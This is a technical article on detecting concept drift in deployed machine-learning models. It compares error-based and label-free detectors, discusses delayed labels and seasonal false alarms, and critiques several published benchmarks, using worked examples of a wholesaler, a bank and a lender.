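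| Adaptive tree | ADWIN | 4,365 | 405 | 30% | 7.2 |
| Adaptive tree | CUSUM | 28,891 | 841 | 30% | 22.9 |
| Adaptive tree | DDM | 23,130 | 358 | 80% | 14.4 |

A standard score in this field divides the time between false alarms by the detection delay, then multiplies the result by the share of drifts found. By this measure, DDM is the best of the three detectors when used with Naive Bayes and the worst when used with a Hoeffding tree.

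The scoring method partly explains the reversal. DDM won with Naive Bayes despite missing 70% of the drifts, largely because it raised so few false alarms. On missed drifts alone, ADWIN was first or joint first with every learner. The learner also matters, since DDM's false alarms were about 170 times as frequent with the Hoeffding tree as with Naive Bayes. The adaptive tree contains its own ADWIN, so it may adapt to a drift before an outside detector has enough evidence to signal one. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) therefore used the plain tree to count drifts.

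For their main comparison, Iovine and colleagues built a deliberately simple learner called Sliding Heatmap. It divides the range of inputs into a grid, counts the labels of the last W cases in each cell, and predicts the most common label in the cell where a new case falls. They ran ten detectors with default settings on 16 real and artificial datasets. Their "nine learner configurations" are nine combinations of window length and grid size for Sliding Heatmap, so the comparison covers only one kind of learner.

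An alarm counted as correct if it came within W cases of a drift, and further alarms in that period counted neither for nor against the detector. The new score has a maximum of 1:

score = share of drifts found × (1 − share of alarms that are false) × (1 − delay/W)

If a detector finds three quarters of the drifts, a quarter of its alarms are false, and its average delay is a fifth of W, its score is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.8, or 0.45. A detector that misses most drifts now loses most of its score, however rare its false alarms are.

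| Measure | Did well | Did badly |
|---|---|---|
| Drifts found | ADWIN | OPTWIN, EWMA chart |
| Few false alarms | Page-Hinkley, DDM | SEED, RDDM, ADWIN |
| Short delay | ADWIN, CUSUM, HDDM, SEED | Page-Hinkley, DDM |
| Same score across the nine settings | SEED | DDM |

RDDM extends DDM, HDDM uses the same kind of bound as ADWIN, and SEED compares short-term with long-term error statistics. OPTWIN also adjusts its window, and the EWMA chart gives recent errors more weight. Both missed so many drifts that Iovine and colleagues left them out of some comparisons. The four fastest methods also did well on the overall score. Page-Hinkley and DDM stayed competitive because they raised few false alarms.

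Most detectors did worse on gradual drift. DDM, for example, detects it late because the early part of the rise in errors looks like noise and DDM mixes it into the average. Suppose that after 400 stable cases, the wholesaler's error rate climbs steadily from 10% to 20% over 2,000 cases instead of doubling overnight. DDM then declares drift about 1,600 cases into the climb, when the error rate has already reached 18%. After the overnight doubling, it takes 180 cases.

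### Testing detectors on real data

Artificial streams are simpler than real data, but on real data nobody usually knows when drift occurred. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, worked around this by adding drift themselves. They took seven real datasets and shuffled each one to remove any drift already in it. They then introduced one change at a random point in the second half, and repeated this 50 times for each kind of change:

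- dropping some cases of one class, which produces label shift
- dropping cases with high values of one input, which produces covariate shift
- giving cases of one class a different label, which produces concept drift
- rearranging the inputs, as if someone had mixed up the columns of a spreadsheet

Each change was either abrupt or gradual. For each dataset, Cerqueira and colleagues tuned the detectors on the other six, so no detector was tuned on the data used to test it. They then ranked 14 detectors by an F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of drifts found.

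SEED and STEPD, which compares recent accuracy with overall accuracy, did best overall. When labels changed abruptly, their average ranks were 1.1 and 2.4, compared with 7.1 for ADWIN and 9.9 for DDM. Page-Hinkley and EWMA ranked near the bottom almost everywhere, even after tuning. Gradual drift was again harder to detect. Two detectors that don't use labels could find changes in the inputs but did poorly when only the labels changed.

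SEED shows the same strengths in both benchmarks, but the results for Page-Hinkley differ. Cerqueira and colleagues tuned the detectors and Iovine and colleagues did not, but tuning can't explain why Page-Hinkley did worse in the benchmark by Cerqueira and colleagues. Their scoring may explain more. Their F1 score can count repeated alarms after one drift as several correct ones, which favours detectors that fire often, and Page-Hinkley fires rarely. They also expect an alarm whenever the inputs change, even if the model's errors don't, so an error-based detector can lose points for sensibly staying silent.

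Shuffling also removes seasonal and weekend patterns, as well as the clusters of errors that occur when a storm makes every prediction wrong at once. Detectors will probably raise more false alarms on the wholesaler's actual records than on a shuffled copy, and neither benchmark measures how many more. She could reasonably start with SEED or ADWIN, run it on a past season she remembers well, and check whether the alarms match anything that happened.

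### Late and missing labels

Both benchmarks supply the label right after each prediction, but a bank may wait weeks for a customer to dispute a fraudulent payment. Until then, its drift detector measures the model's performance on older cases.

Alencar, Cassales and colleagues (2026), in *Concept drift detection in delayed and partially labeled data streams*, measured the effect of late labels on drift detection in seven kinds of artificial stream. Each stream had 100,000 cases and four drifts, 20,000 cases apart. When labels came 10,000 cases late, ADWIN found all four abrupt drifts on five of the seven streams. On two of those five, MIXED and SINE, its average delay was 10,032 cases. ADWIN therefore needed an average of only 32 labelled cases to detect each drift, but by the time they arrived, the model had been making bad predictions for half the period until the next drift. In a separate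 demonstration with ADWIN, late labels cut the model's accuracy from 81% to 66%. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) had shown a similar loss.

Detectors that rely on labels could not have responded to a drift within 10,000 cases in this experiment, because no label from after the drift existed until then. Average delays well below that figure must therefore include false alarms that happened to fall soon after a drift. For example, a rank-sum test that compared small windows of errors was credited with finding all four drifts on MIXED with an average delay of 0.04 cases. It raised about 2,400 alarms on that stream, so some were bound to fall close to a drift, and Alencar and colleagues also attribute the short delay to false alarms. ADWIN's average delay of 3,660 cases on another stream is suspect for the same reason.

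Missing labels impair drift detection more than late labels do. When Alencar and colleagues removed 99% of the labels, ADWIN found a median of 1, 0, 0, 4, 1, 4 and 0 of the four abrupt drifts on the seven streams. This is about what ADWIN's formula predicts, since with only 200 labels on each side of a drift, the error rate has to rise by about 26 points to trigger an alarm. The two streams with a median of four were MIXED and SINE. In the versions of these streams that Gama and colleagues used to test DDM, a drift reverses the right answers, so the error rate rises very sharply. ADWIN would miss a change like the competitor's arrival, which adds 10 points.

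Alencar and colleagues also report very many false alarms when most labels are missing, but this result is doubtful. They report a median of 378 alarms for DDM on MIXED. The stream had about 1,000 labels, and DDM waits for 30 labelled cases after each reset, so it could have raised at most about 33 alarms. The program probably counted the same alarm again at every unlabelled case that followed.

The harm from delayed labels also depends on the drift. *When Does Oversampling Help?* delayed the labels on six real streams. On two streams with at most one detected drift, the score barely fell. On the electricity records, where ADWIN detected 76 drifts, the score dropped sharply with even a slight delay, then levelled off as the delay grew. On other streams, the score fell steadily. The number of drifts alone did not predict the harm, which the paper suggests depends on how far each drift moves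 the boundary between the classes.

Labels can also be missing because of the model's decisions. A lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. If people whom the model rejects become good risks, the errors never appear in the records, and a detector that tracks errors will miss the change. A lender could get those labels by approving a few rejected applicants at random, though some of these loans would go bad.

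Prati and de Faria tried using the model's own probabilities in place of labels that had not yet arrived. If the model gives a payment a 30% chance of being fraudulent, their method counts it as 0.3 of a fraud until the label arrives. This recovered recall in some real settings but only partly corrected the other measures. The method works only as well as the probabilities are calibrated, and concept drift is likely to spoil the calibration just when the wholesaler or the bank needs the estimate most.

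## What can be detected before the true outcomes arrive?

The labels needed to check a model's predictions can arrive long after the predictions are made. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, puts the delay at 12 to 36 months for consumer loans and 30 to 180 days for fraud. Some labels are delayed by definition. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, point out that a subscription service counts a customer as lost only after a period of inactivity.

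Detectors that track errors can't work until the true outcomes arrive, but a lender, for example, still has every applicant's details and every prediction the model makes. Label-free methods use such data to test whether the inputs have changed or to estimate how accurate the model still is.

### Comparing new inputs with old ones

Banks have long used the population stability index (PSI) to monitor credit scores. The user divides an input into bins, such as temperature bands, and compares each bin's share of recent cases with its share in the reference window:

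PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Suppose half the days in the ice-cream wholesaler's records are above 20 degrees. If 70% of recent days are above 20 degrees, PSI is 0.2 × ln(1.4) − 0.2 × ln(0.6), or 0.17. If 75% are, PSI is 0.27, which exceeds the usual alarm threshold of 0.2. That threshold is a rule of thumb, and it is the same whether the recent data covers 30 days or 30,000.

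The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test needs no bins. For every temperature, it compares the share of old days that were colder with the share of new days that were colder, and it uses the largest gap. In the hot June, 20% of days were cool, compared with 60% in the records, so the gap is at least 40 percentage points. With 366 days of records and 30 new days, a gap of 26 points is enough for an alarm at the 5% level, while with a million cases on each side, 0.2 points would be enough. The test assumes that cases are independent, but consecutive days usually have similar weather, so 30 days of temperatures are weaker evidence than 30 independent cases would be.

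PSI and KS normally check one input at a time, so they miss changes in how inputs combine. If hot days used to fall on any day of the week and now fall only on weekdays, neither temperature nor weekday has changed when taken alone. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole cases. It gives each pair of cases a similarity between 0 and 1, commonly

similarity = exp(−distance² / 2σ²)

where σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. It then adds the average similarity between pairs of old cases to the average between pairs of new cases, and subtracts twice the average between old and new cases. The result is close to zero if the old and new cases come from the same distribution.

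A program usually checks whether an MMD value is too large to be chance by shuffling the old and new cases together, splitting them at random, and recalculating MMD, perhaps 100 times. This is slow because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of cases. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* proposes calculating distances within small batches and applying a t-test to the results. By its formulas, splitting 5,000 cases into 50 batches of 100 takes about one five-thousandth of the computation needed for 100 shuffles. The method was tested only on simulated data, and the t-test again assumes that cases are independent.

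Another approach is to train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones, then test it on cases held back from training. An AUC of about 50% is no better than guessing and gives no sign of change. A higher AUC means that the old and new cases differ, and the inputs the classifier relies on most suggest what has changed.

### How often do these tests raise false alarms?

Monitoring software may run such tests every day on every input, so small false-alarm rates add up. With 14 independent inputs and a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one is 51% a day (1 − 0.95^14), or about 15 days a month. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which limits the chance of any false alarm to at most 5% a day. It also makes the tests less sensitive. With 14 inputs, the gap needed for a KS alarm grows by about 31%.

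Repeating a test over time raises the chance of a false alarm. In simulations from *Monitoring Machine Learning Models* (2023), repeated, uncorrected t-tests far exceeded their nominal 5% false-alarm rate, while CUSUM-based methods stayed close to it. Too many false alarms lead to alarm fatigue, in which engineers start to ignore the monitor or switch it off.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured false alarms using American census records on about 30,000 people. In the first experiment, Singh drew a random batch of records on each of 30 simulated days, with no drift. In the second, Singh gradually shifted people's ages by up to 20 years over ten days. Each experiment was repeated five times. The last two columns of the table are for batches of 200 records.

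| Detector | False-alarm days out of 30, batches of 50 | Batches of 100 | Batches of 200 | Drift days detected, 5-year shift | Drift days detected, 20-year shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30.0 | 29.0 | 1.6 | 40% | 84% |
| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 30% | 90% |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 8% | 74% |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0% | 0% |
| Classifier | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0% | 46% |

LSDD, short for "least-squares density difference", is another method based on similarities between whole cases.

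PSI's false alarms come from sampling noise. When the shares differ only slightly, PSI is close to the chi-squared statistic divided by the batch size, and chance alone gives that statistic an average of one less than the number of bins. Without any drift, therefore,

average PSI ≈ (bins − 1) / batch size

With 10 bins and batches of 50, the average is 0.18, almost at the alarm threshold before anything has changed.

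Singh reports using 10 bins, but the software probably used about 30, because 10 doesn't fit the results for larger batches. With 10 bins and batches of 100, chance should push PSI above 0.2 on less than one day in 30 for a single input, and on about seven days for at least one of 14 inputs, but Singh counted 29 days. With 30 bins and a single input, chance would cause alarms on about 30 days for batches of 50, 27 for batches of 100, 12 for 150 and 3 for 200. Singh counted 30, 29, 12 and 2.

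The wholesaler would have the same problem, because dividing a month of temperatures into 10 bins would give an average PSI of about 0.3 by chance alone. She could use two or three bins instead, or set a threshold by drawing many random batches of the same size as hers from her old data and calculating the PSI of each. For 10 bins and batches of 50, a threshold of about 0.43 would limit false alarms to 1% of days.

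MMD had few false alarms but missed every injected shift. Singh blames the default kernel settings, and the scale of the inputs may be part of the reason. The census data includes a statistical weight that runs into the hundreds of thousands, and Singh doesn't mention rescaling it. Without rescaling, a 20-year change in age would barely affect the distance between two people's records. The result therefore counts against the default settings more than against MMD itself.

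Singh also writes that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the published tables show identical counts with and without it. A single test at the 5% level should produce an average of 1.5 false-alarm days in 30. The supposedly uncorrected KS test produced fewer, so the software may have applied the correction both times.

The KS test had the best balance in this study, but the setup favoured it. Singh used one dataset and simulated drift in a single input, which suits a test that checks inputs one at a time. The days were also random draws from the same records, whereas real days differ by weekday and season, so a reference window from summer can set off an alarm every winter.

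### Why inputs are not enough

When the wholesaler's competitor arrives, orders change but temperatures don't, so PSI, KS, MMD and the classifier can't detect the change. A better test of the inputs wouldn't help, because if P(x) is unchanged, anything calculated from the inputs alone has the same distribution before and after the change. This includes the model's predictions and confidence, since the model calculates both from the inputs.

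*Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) proves a version of this for models that rank shares. If only P(y|x) changes, no summary of error estimates based on the inputs can detect the change better than chance. The paper gets around this limit by using early labels, which are outcomes from part of the forecast period.

Solozobov demonstrated the limit on 1.37 million loans from 2008 to 2018. Solozobov trained a simple model on the 2008 loans, then reversed a growing share of the later outcomes, from 3% in 2009 to 25% from 2013 on. Four label-free monitors gave exactly the same readings with and without the reversals. This was inevitable because none of them used the outcomes, and Solozobov presents the result as a check on the software.

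In practice, concept drift often changes some input as well. The competitor's arrival doesn't affect the weather, but it might affect how often kiosks phone to ask about prices, which the wholesaler could record. The way inputs move over time can also reveal drift. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) describes groups of cases that move gradually until the overall picture looks much as it did at the start, but with different labels. Comparing only the first and last months would miss this change, but a program that followed the groups from week to week could trace it.

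Inputs can also change without harming the model's performance. The hot June gives a PSI of 0.72, though the model is as reliable on hot days as before. Features in a fraud dataset also shifted without loss of accuracy. Tests on inputs can therefore be too sensitive, as *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) notes. Solozobov cites a study of supply-chain models in which every KS test was highly significant but none of the changes mattered in practice.

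The loan data shows how little a lender can learn from such an alarm. Even without the reversed outcomes, PSI for the inputs was above 0.5 in every year after 2008, twice Solozobov's alarm threshold of 0.25, and from 2012 on all four monitors were above their thresholds. When Solozobov added heavy random noise to three inputs, PSI in 2013 rose only from 1.89 to 1.94. Solozobov concludes that the raw readings can distinguish such damage from natural drift, but this requires a clean copy of the same year's data, which Solozobov acknowledges an operator doesn't have.

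### Estimating accuracy without labels

A lender would rather know the model's current accuracy than whether its inputs have changed. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that, without further assumptions, estimating current accuracy from unlabeled data is as hard as finding the new P(y|x). A lender who knew the new P(y|x) could use it to predict outcomes directly and would not need the old model.

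The wholesaler's freezers show why. As before, 10% are faulty, and 90% of faulty ones and 10% of sound ones read warm. She treats every warm reading as a fault, which is right for 90% of freezers. One month the share of warm readings rises from 18% to 34%. Here are three possible explanations:

| Explanation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| An ageing batch has raised the share of faulty freezers to 30% (label shift) | 90% |
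| Warm readings are more common but still mean a 50% chance of a fault (covariate shift) | 82% |
| Hot weather is warming sound freezers, and 10% are still faulty (concept drift) | 74% |

The readings are identical in all three cases, so no calculation based on them can tell her which accuracy is right.

She can estimate accuracy if she assumes one explanation. Under covariate shift, she can use importance weighting, which weights each old labelled case in proportion to how much more or less common cases like it have become. The weight is the new P(x) divided by the old. This works only if the old data includes cases like the new ones. Under label shift, the weight is the new P(y) divided by the old, and she can estimate the new P(y) from the share of warm readings. Garg and colleagues show that a method right under one assumption can be wrong under the other.

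A fault in the data can also look like a change in the world. Leest and colleagues studied a model that predicts which users will leave a music streaming service. Users who listen less are more likely to leave. But if the company's database fails to match users to their listening records, the model receives zeros for people who are as active as ever. Leest and colleagues simulated both situations and compared three estimates of the model's F1 score. The first assumed no change, the second used importance weighting, and the third used optimal transport, which matches new cases to old labelled ones on the assumption that the recorded inputs have changed but the outcomes haven't. The table gives the average error of each estimate.

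| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A fault set activity to zero for half the records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method did well when its assumption held, but did worse than assuming no change when it didn't. When both changes happened together, assuming no change worked best of the three, probably because the two changes moved the F1 score in opposite directions. Leest and colleagues recommend recording faults in the data pipeline directly and reproducing them on old labelled data, instead of guessing the cause from the inputs.

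### Using the model's confidence

The most common estimates of accuracy use the model's own probabilities. The wholesaler's model was right on 84% of days in a normal year and 72% in the mild year. If its confidence matches its accuracy on each kind of day, its average confidence also falls from 84% to 72%, so she can use that average to estimate accuracy. In the year the competitor opens, accuracy again falls to 72%, but average confidence stays at 84% because the weather is normal.

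The same idea gives estimates of precision and recall. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) sets out the formulas, which are part of the open-source program NannyML. Suppose a bank's model flags 100 payments, each with an estimated 70% chance of being fraudulent, and passes 900, each with a 2% chance. If the probabilities are right, the bank should have caught about 70 frauds and missed about 18, so its estimated precision is 70% and its estimated recall is 70/88, or about 80%. The bank can calculate these estimates the same day, months before the last customer disputes a payment.

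Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, adjusted the networks' probabilities until the estimated accuracy matched the real accuracy on labelled data. They adjusted each class separately, because models trained on unbalanced data are often overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. A single correction for all classes can get the average right while making the estimates for rare diseases worse. Their method, which also combines several measures of confidence, cut the estimation error by 43% on real-world classification tasks. But Li and colleagues focused mainly on changes in how images are taken, such as a different scanner, where the right diagnosis for a patient stays the same.

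Garg and colleagues estimate accuracy using a confidence threshold instead of an average. If a model is right on 84% of old labelled cases, they find the confidence level that 84% of those cases exceed. If only 72% of new cases exceed that level, they estimate that the model is right on 72% of the new cases. On a range of image and text datasets, this method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. They note that their proof implies the method must fail on some kinds of shift.

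All these methods depend on confidence still matching accuracy after the change. According to *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), it often doesn't, even under covariate shift. The problem is worse under concept drift because a model can stay confident while its answers become wrong, as *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out. A fall in average confidence is therefore a good reason to investigate, but steady confidence is weak evidence that the model still works.

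### Newer detectors

Some recent detectors try to raise an alarm only when a change is harmful. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) uses disagreement between models. Suppose a straight line and a curve both fit the wholesaler's records, which cover days between 12 and 26 degrees. At 20 degrees they predict nearly the same orders, but at 34 degrees their predictions are far apart, so at least one must be badly wrong. Disagreement is a sign that the old data isn't enough to determine what to predict for the new cases.

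The D3M detector samples many variants of a neural network's last layer that are all plausible given the training data. For batches of old cases, it records how much the model disagrees with the variant that differs from it most. It raises an alarm when this disagreement on a new batch is greater than, say, 90% of the recorded values. Because the threshold comes from batches of the same size, it allows for sampling noise, unlike PSI's fixed threshold.

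Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three datasets where the model was known to have become less accurate. With batches of 50 cases, D3M detected the drop 99% of the time on microscope images of lymph nodes, 74% on everyday photographs and 69% on heart-disease records. The heart-disease figure is unreliable because its standard deviation was 33 points across ten runs. A classifier trained to tell old cases from new detected the drop 98% of the time on the heart-disease records but only 4% on the photographs, so D3M was more consistent across datasets.

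Another test used a model trained on hospital records from before 2018 to predict deaths within 14 days. The patients changed over the following years, but the model lost little or no accuracy, and D3M raised fewer false alarms than the other detectors. Fewer false alarms are its main advantage over tests on inputs. However, the proof that D3M works assumes that P(y|x) stays the same. After the competitor opens, the line and the curve still agree about a 20-degree day even though both are wrong.

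*Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (Tziouvaras, Fortuna and colleagues, 2025) reported high scores for two other detectors. One trains a second model on the deployed model's most confident answers to new cases and checks whether its learning progresses as it did on the old data. The other checks whether patterns learned from the new inputs change how well a model learns the old task. On the task of locating devices by radio signal strength, the detectors had F1 scores of 0.88 and 0.94 and raised no false alarms on 20 batches without drift. On the task of finding faults in wireless links, they scored 1.00 and 0.80.

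The fault-finding test had only eight batches, five of them with drift, so a detector that flagged every batch would have scored 0.77. In both tests the drift consisted of new classes, such as locations missing from the training data. New classes change the inputs as well as the right answers, so these scores don't contradict the limit on label-free detection.

*Balancing Efficiency and Sensitivity in Embedding-Based Concept Drift Detection for Deep Learning* (Bruin, 2025) monitored a recommendation model on eight years of Amazon reviews, using distances between the numerical vectors that the model derives from its inputs. This method raised alarms an average of 87 days before performance dropped, but it also raised more false alarms than methods that compared whole distributions. A detector that raises alarms often will usually have raised one some time before any given drop, so the 87 days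 may overstate how much warning it gave.

No label-free method can rule out concept drift, so Solozobov recommends checking a sample of cases by hand at regular intervals. A small sample can be enough. If a model used to be right 84% of the time, checking 100 randomly chosen cases gives an estimate of its current accuracy with a standard error of about 4 percentage points, which would make a fall to 72% fairly clear. A bank can investigate 100 payments this week instead of waiting for customers to complain. A lender has to wait for defaults, but within weeks it can count missed first payments, which are an early, imperfect sign of which loans will fail.

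## How do seasonal patterns mislead models and their monitors?

Seasonal shifts are easy to anticipate, but they still cause three kinds of error. A drift detector can flag an ordinary winter as drift. A model that learns only from recent data can lose over the summer what it learned about winter. A training label can record a customer's quiet season as a decline. The label error is the hardest to notice because a model that reproduces it scores well.

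### Alarms over an ordinary season

If a drift detector's reference window pools the whole year, ordinary seasonal changes look like drift. In the ice-cream wholesaler's records, 40% of days are hot. Suppose 10% of days are hot in a normal April and 80% in a normal July. Compared with the full records, April then has a population stability index (PSI) of 0.54 and July has 0.72, both far above the usual alarm threshold of 0.2.

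Daily patterns can also mislead a monitor. *Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes an experiment with a payment provider whose hourly number of transactions rose and fell over the day, while the training data pooled all hours. The distance between live and training data grew large at some hours, although nothing unusual had happened. The distance stayed small when the monitor compared live data only with training data from the same time of day. *Finding Needle in a Million Metrics* (2016) describes an advertising platform that compared 24-hour periods one day and seven days apart to allow for daily and weekly patterns.

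For yearly patterns, the wholesaler can use a same-season reference window, comparing each June with past Junes. An ordinary June then raises no alarm, while the hot June, with 80% hot days instead of the usual 50%, still has a population stability index (PSI) of 0.42. But the smaller reference window makes PSI noisier. With 10 bins and two past Junes, the average PSI from chance alone rises from about 0.3 to about 0.45.

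She also needs to compare against more than one past year. PSI stays the same when the two months being compared are swapped, so if the hot June is her only reference, the ordinary June after it will also score 0.42. Economists call this a base effect, and KBC's *Seasonal effects are not base effects* warns that it can bias year-on-year inflation figures, even though they avoid seasonal effects. Alternatively, she could fit the seasonal pattern first and look for drift in what remains, as in *Real-time Drift Detection on Time-series Data* (2021).

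Detectors that track errors have a similar problem, because some seasons are harder to predict than others. Raisch, Langtry and colleagues (2025) forecast indoor temperatures in simulated houses in *Adapting to Change*. Their models were much more accurate in winter, when the heating keeps rooms near a set temperature, than in summer, when the weather determines the room temperature. A detector calibrated on winter errors could raise an alarm every summer, and retraining would not bring the error down to its winter level.

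### Forgetting winter during the summer

When a neural network learns from new data, it can overwrite what it learned from older data, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Hallak and Kem (2025), in *Benchmarking Catastrophic Forgetting Mitigation Methods in Federated Time Series Forecasting*, measured it with hourly records from 12 air-quality stations in Beijing. They trained a network on a full year, then updated it on one season at a time for 11 seasons. After the last update, its errors on earlier seasons were higher than they had been just after it learned those seasons, by about 3% for temperature and a little over 6% for wind speed and fine-particle pollution.

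Replay, which mixes a sample of stored older data into each update, removed the loss. Hallak and Kem's published averages don't fully agree with one another, so these sizes are approximate, but replay beat plain updating on all their accuracy measures. The forgetting was also mild enough that, for temperature, plain updating still did better on each new season than a model that was never updated.

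Calendar inputs, such as the month or the day of the week, can remove seasonal drift, but they don't prevent forgetting. The Beijing data included the season as an input, but the network still got worse at earlier seasons. Calendar inputs help only if the training data keeps examples from every season.

Raisch and colleagues updated their model each month on the newest month of data plus three months from a year earlier. At the end of September, for example, the model trained on that September and on the previous year's August, September and October, so it had recently seen October data when October began. In the fifth year its typical error was 0.072 degrees, compared with 0.084 for a model updated on the newest month only. In the first year, when there was no earlier year's data to add, the two models' errors were nearly equal.

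It is unclear whether the season explains the gain. The method trained on four months of data instead of one, and Raisch and colleagues did not test an update on the four most recent months. Updating on all past data worked just as well (0.071), which suggests that some of the gain came from the amount of data.

### Storing a model for each season

Another way to handle recurring drift is to keep the winter model and reuse it the next winter, as Widmer and Kubat's FLORA3 did with sets of rules. The program has to recognize that an old situation has returned. *Fingerprinting Concepts in Data Streams with Supervised and Unsupervised Meta-Information* (2026) proposes storing a "fingerprint" of each situation so that the program can recognize it later.

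The benefit of storing a seasonal model depends on how long relearning would take. Suppose the wholesaler's stored winter model is right 84% of the time, and a new model would reach 60%, 70% and 78% in its first three weeks and 84% from then on. Over a 26-week season, the stored model would add an average of (24 + 14 + 6)/26, or about 1.7 percentage points of accuracy.

In *Recall or Relearn?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derived a formula of this kind and tested it with a model that predicts from labelled examples without retraining, so storing a season only requires storing its examples. Using stored examples beat starting afresh by up to 8.5 points on artificial streams that were hard to learn, but by 0.1 points on standard artificial streams, where about 200 examples were enough to relearn the pattern.

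The stored-example method was more accurate than using the latest 1,000 examples on 24 of 29 real streams, and its largest gain, 4.7 points, came on a stream with a daily cycle. But using the latest 3,000 examples was better than the method on 21 of the 29 streams and took less than half the computing time. The method was still 0.3 points ahead on average because it did much better on a few streams with sharp drift. Even so, it makes sense to try a longer window first.

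Zhan, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Evolution Pool*, kept a pool of forecasting models and recorded the average and spread of each model's training data. The program uses the model whose recorded values are closest to those of the current data, and starts a new model if none is close enough. Across seven types of network and eight datasets, this cut squared error by an average of 3.5%. The largest cut, 24%, was on exchange rates, which have no obvious seasons. On four years of hourly dew-point readings, which are seasonal, the results ranged from 0.4% better to 1.4% worse.

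The pool can also lose a model before its season returns. If predictions arrive at a steady rate, the program by default deletes a model once it has been idle for more than 1.5 times as long as it was in use. A model used only from December to February would be deleted by mid-July. Zhan and colleagues suggest that operators could move models to disk instead of deleting them, which would be wise for patterns that occur once a year.

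### When a quiet season counts as a decline

Many companies want to predict which customers will buy less. Customers without a contract never formally cancel, so analysts use sales to identify the ones in decline. They commonly pick a date, called the anchor, and compare sales to a customer in the six months after it with sales in the six months before. If sales fall by at least half, they label the customer "declining". Islam and Mohammed (2026) showed in *Seasonal false alarms in customer churn and decline early-warning systems* that this label depends on the time of year.

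A customer might buy 20 units a month from April to September and 10 a month the rest of the year, every year. At the end of September, the last six months total 120 units and the next six will total 60. Comparing these totals would class the customer as declining, even though their buying pattern hasn't changed. Comparing October to March with the same months a year earlier shows no decline, because both periods total 60 units.

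| Anchor (end of month) | Last six months | Next six months | Ratio | Year-over-year ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 120 | 60 | 0.50 | 1 |
| August or October | 110 | 70 | 0.64 | 1 |
| July or November | 100 | 80 | 0.80 | 1 |
| June or December | 90 | 90 | 1.00 | 1 |
| May or January | 80 | 100 | 1.25 | 1 |
| April or February | 70 | 110 | 1.57 | 1 |
| March | 60 | 120 | 2.00 | 1 |

Islam and Mohammed proved that the twelve ratios of a purely seasonal customer always have a geometric mean of 1, so their product is also 1. There are twelve possible six-month totals, and each appears once as the "next six months" and once as the "last six months", so they all cancel. The ratio is therefore above 1 at some anchors and below 1 at others, unless the customer's six-month totals are all equal, as they are when the pattern repeats every six months. Full-year windows avoid the problem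 for all customers.

The proof shows that nearly every seasonal customer will have misleading ratios, but a false label also requires the ratio to reach the threshold. The customer in the example barely reaches it. With summer sales of 19 units a month instead of 20, the lowest ratio would be 0.53, too high for a false label. If sales follow a smooth wave, the best month must be at least about 3.3 times the worst to produce a false label. In Islam and Mohammed's simulations, which added random noise, false labels were common even when the best month was 2.3 times the worst.

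The comparison can also hide a real decline. If the customer loses half its trade at the end of March, it buys 60 units over the next six months, as many as over the winter. The ratio is therefore 1 and the label doesn't indicate a problem, even though the year-over-year ratio is 0.5.

### How much did the year-over-year label change?

Islam and Mohammed work for Field Nation, which runs a marketplace for business services. They began investigating when its system flagged a customer as shrinking while that customer's spending was at a record high. They then measured how many declines under the old label disappeared under the year-over-year one:

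- 37% for individual products in Walmart stores
- 37% for customers of a British wholesaler
- 69% for visitor nights in Australian regions
- 28% for all of the marketplace's regular buyers, and 50% for its larger accounts

Among the larger accounts, the share labelled as declining had ranged from 3.9% at April anchors to 9.1% at November anchors. Under the new label, it stayed between 7.1% and 8.6%.

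The old label compares a customer's current sales with its recent sales, and the new one with the same season last year. In 15% of the declines that disappeared among the larger accounts, the previous year had been poor too, so the old label may well have been right. In another 56%, sales were falling back from a recent spike. Still, where Islam and Mohammed could adjust the sales for season, the adjustment alone removed 83% of the disputed declines.

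The new label also marked declines that the old one had not. Among the larger accounts, it marked 1,405 declines and the old label marked 1,161, but only 583 were common to both. Of the declines that only the new label marked, 46% were again due to the base effect, since they were measured against an unusually strong previous year.

With the same inputs and learning method, a model trained to predict the old label had an AUC of 0.767, and one trained to predict the new label had an AUC of 0.864. Each model was tested against its own label, so the difference shows that the new label is easier to predict, but not that it is right.

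Islam and Mohammed answered this objection by testing both models on simulated data, where the true declines were known. Against those declines, the model trained on the new label had an AUC of 0.78. The model trained on the old label had an AUC of 0.96 against its own label but only 0.44 against the true declines, which is worse than guessing. Adding the month as an input left it at 0.44. A calendar feature can't correct a wrong label and may only help a model reproduce it.

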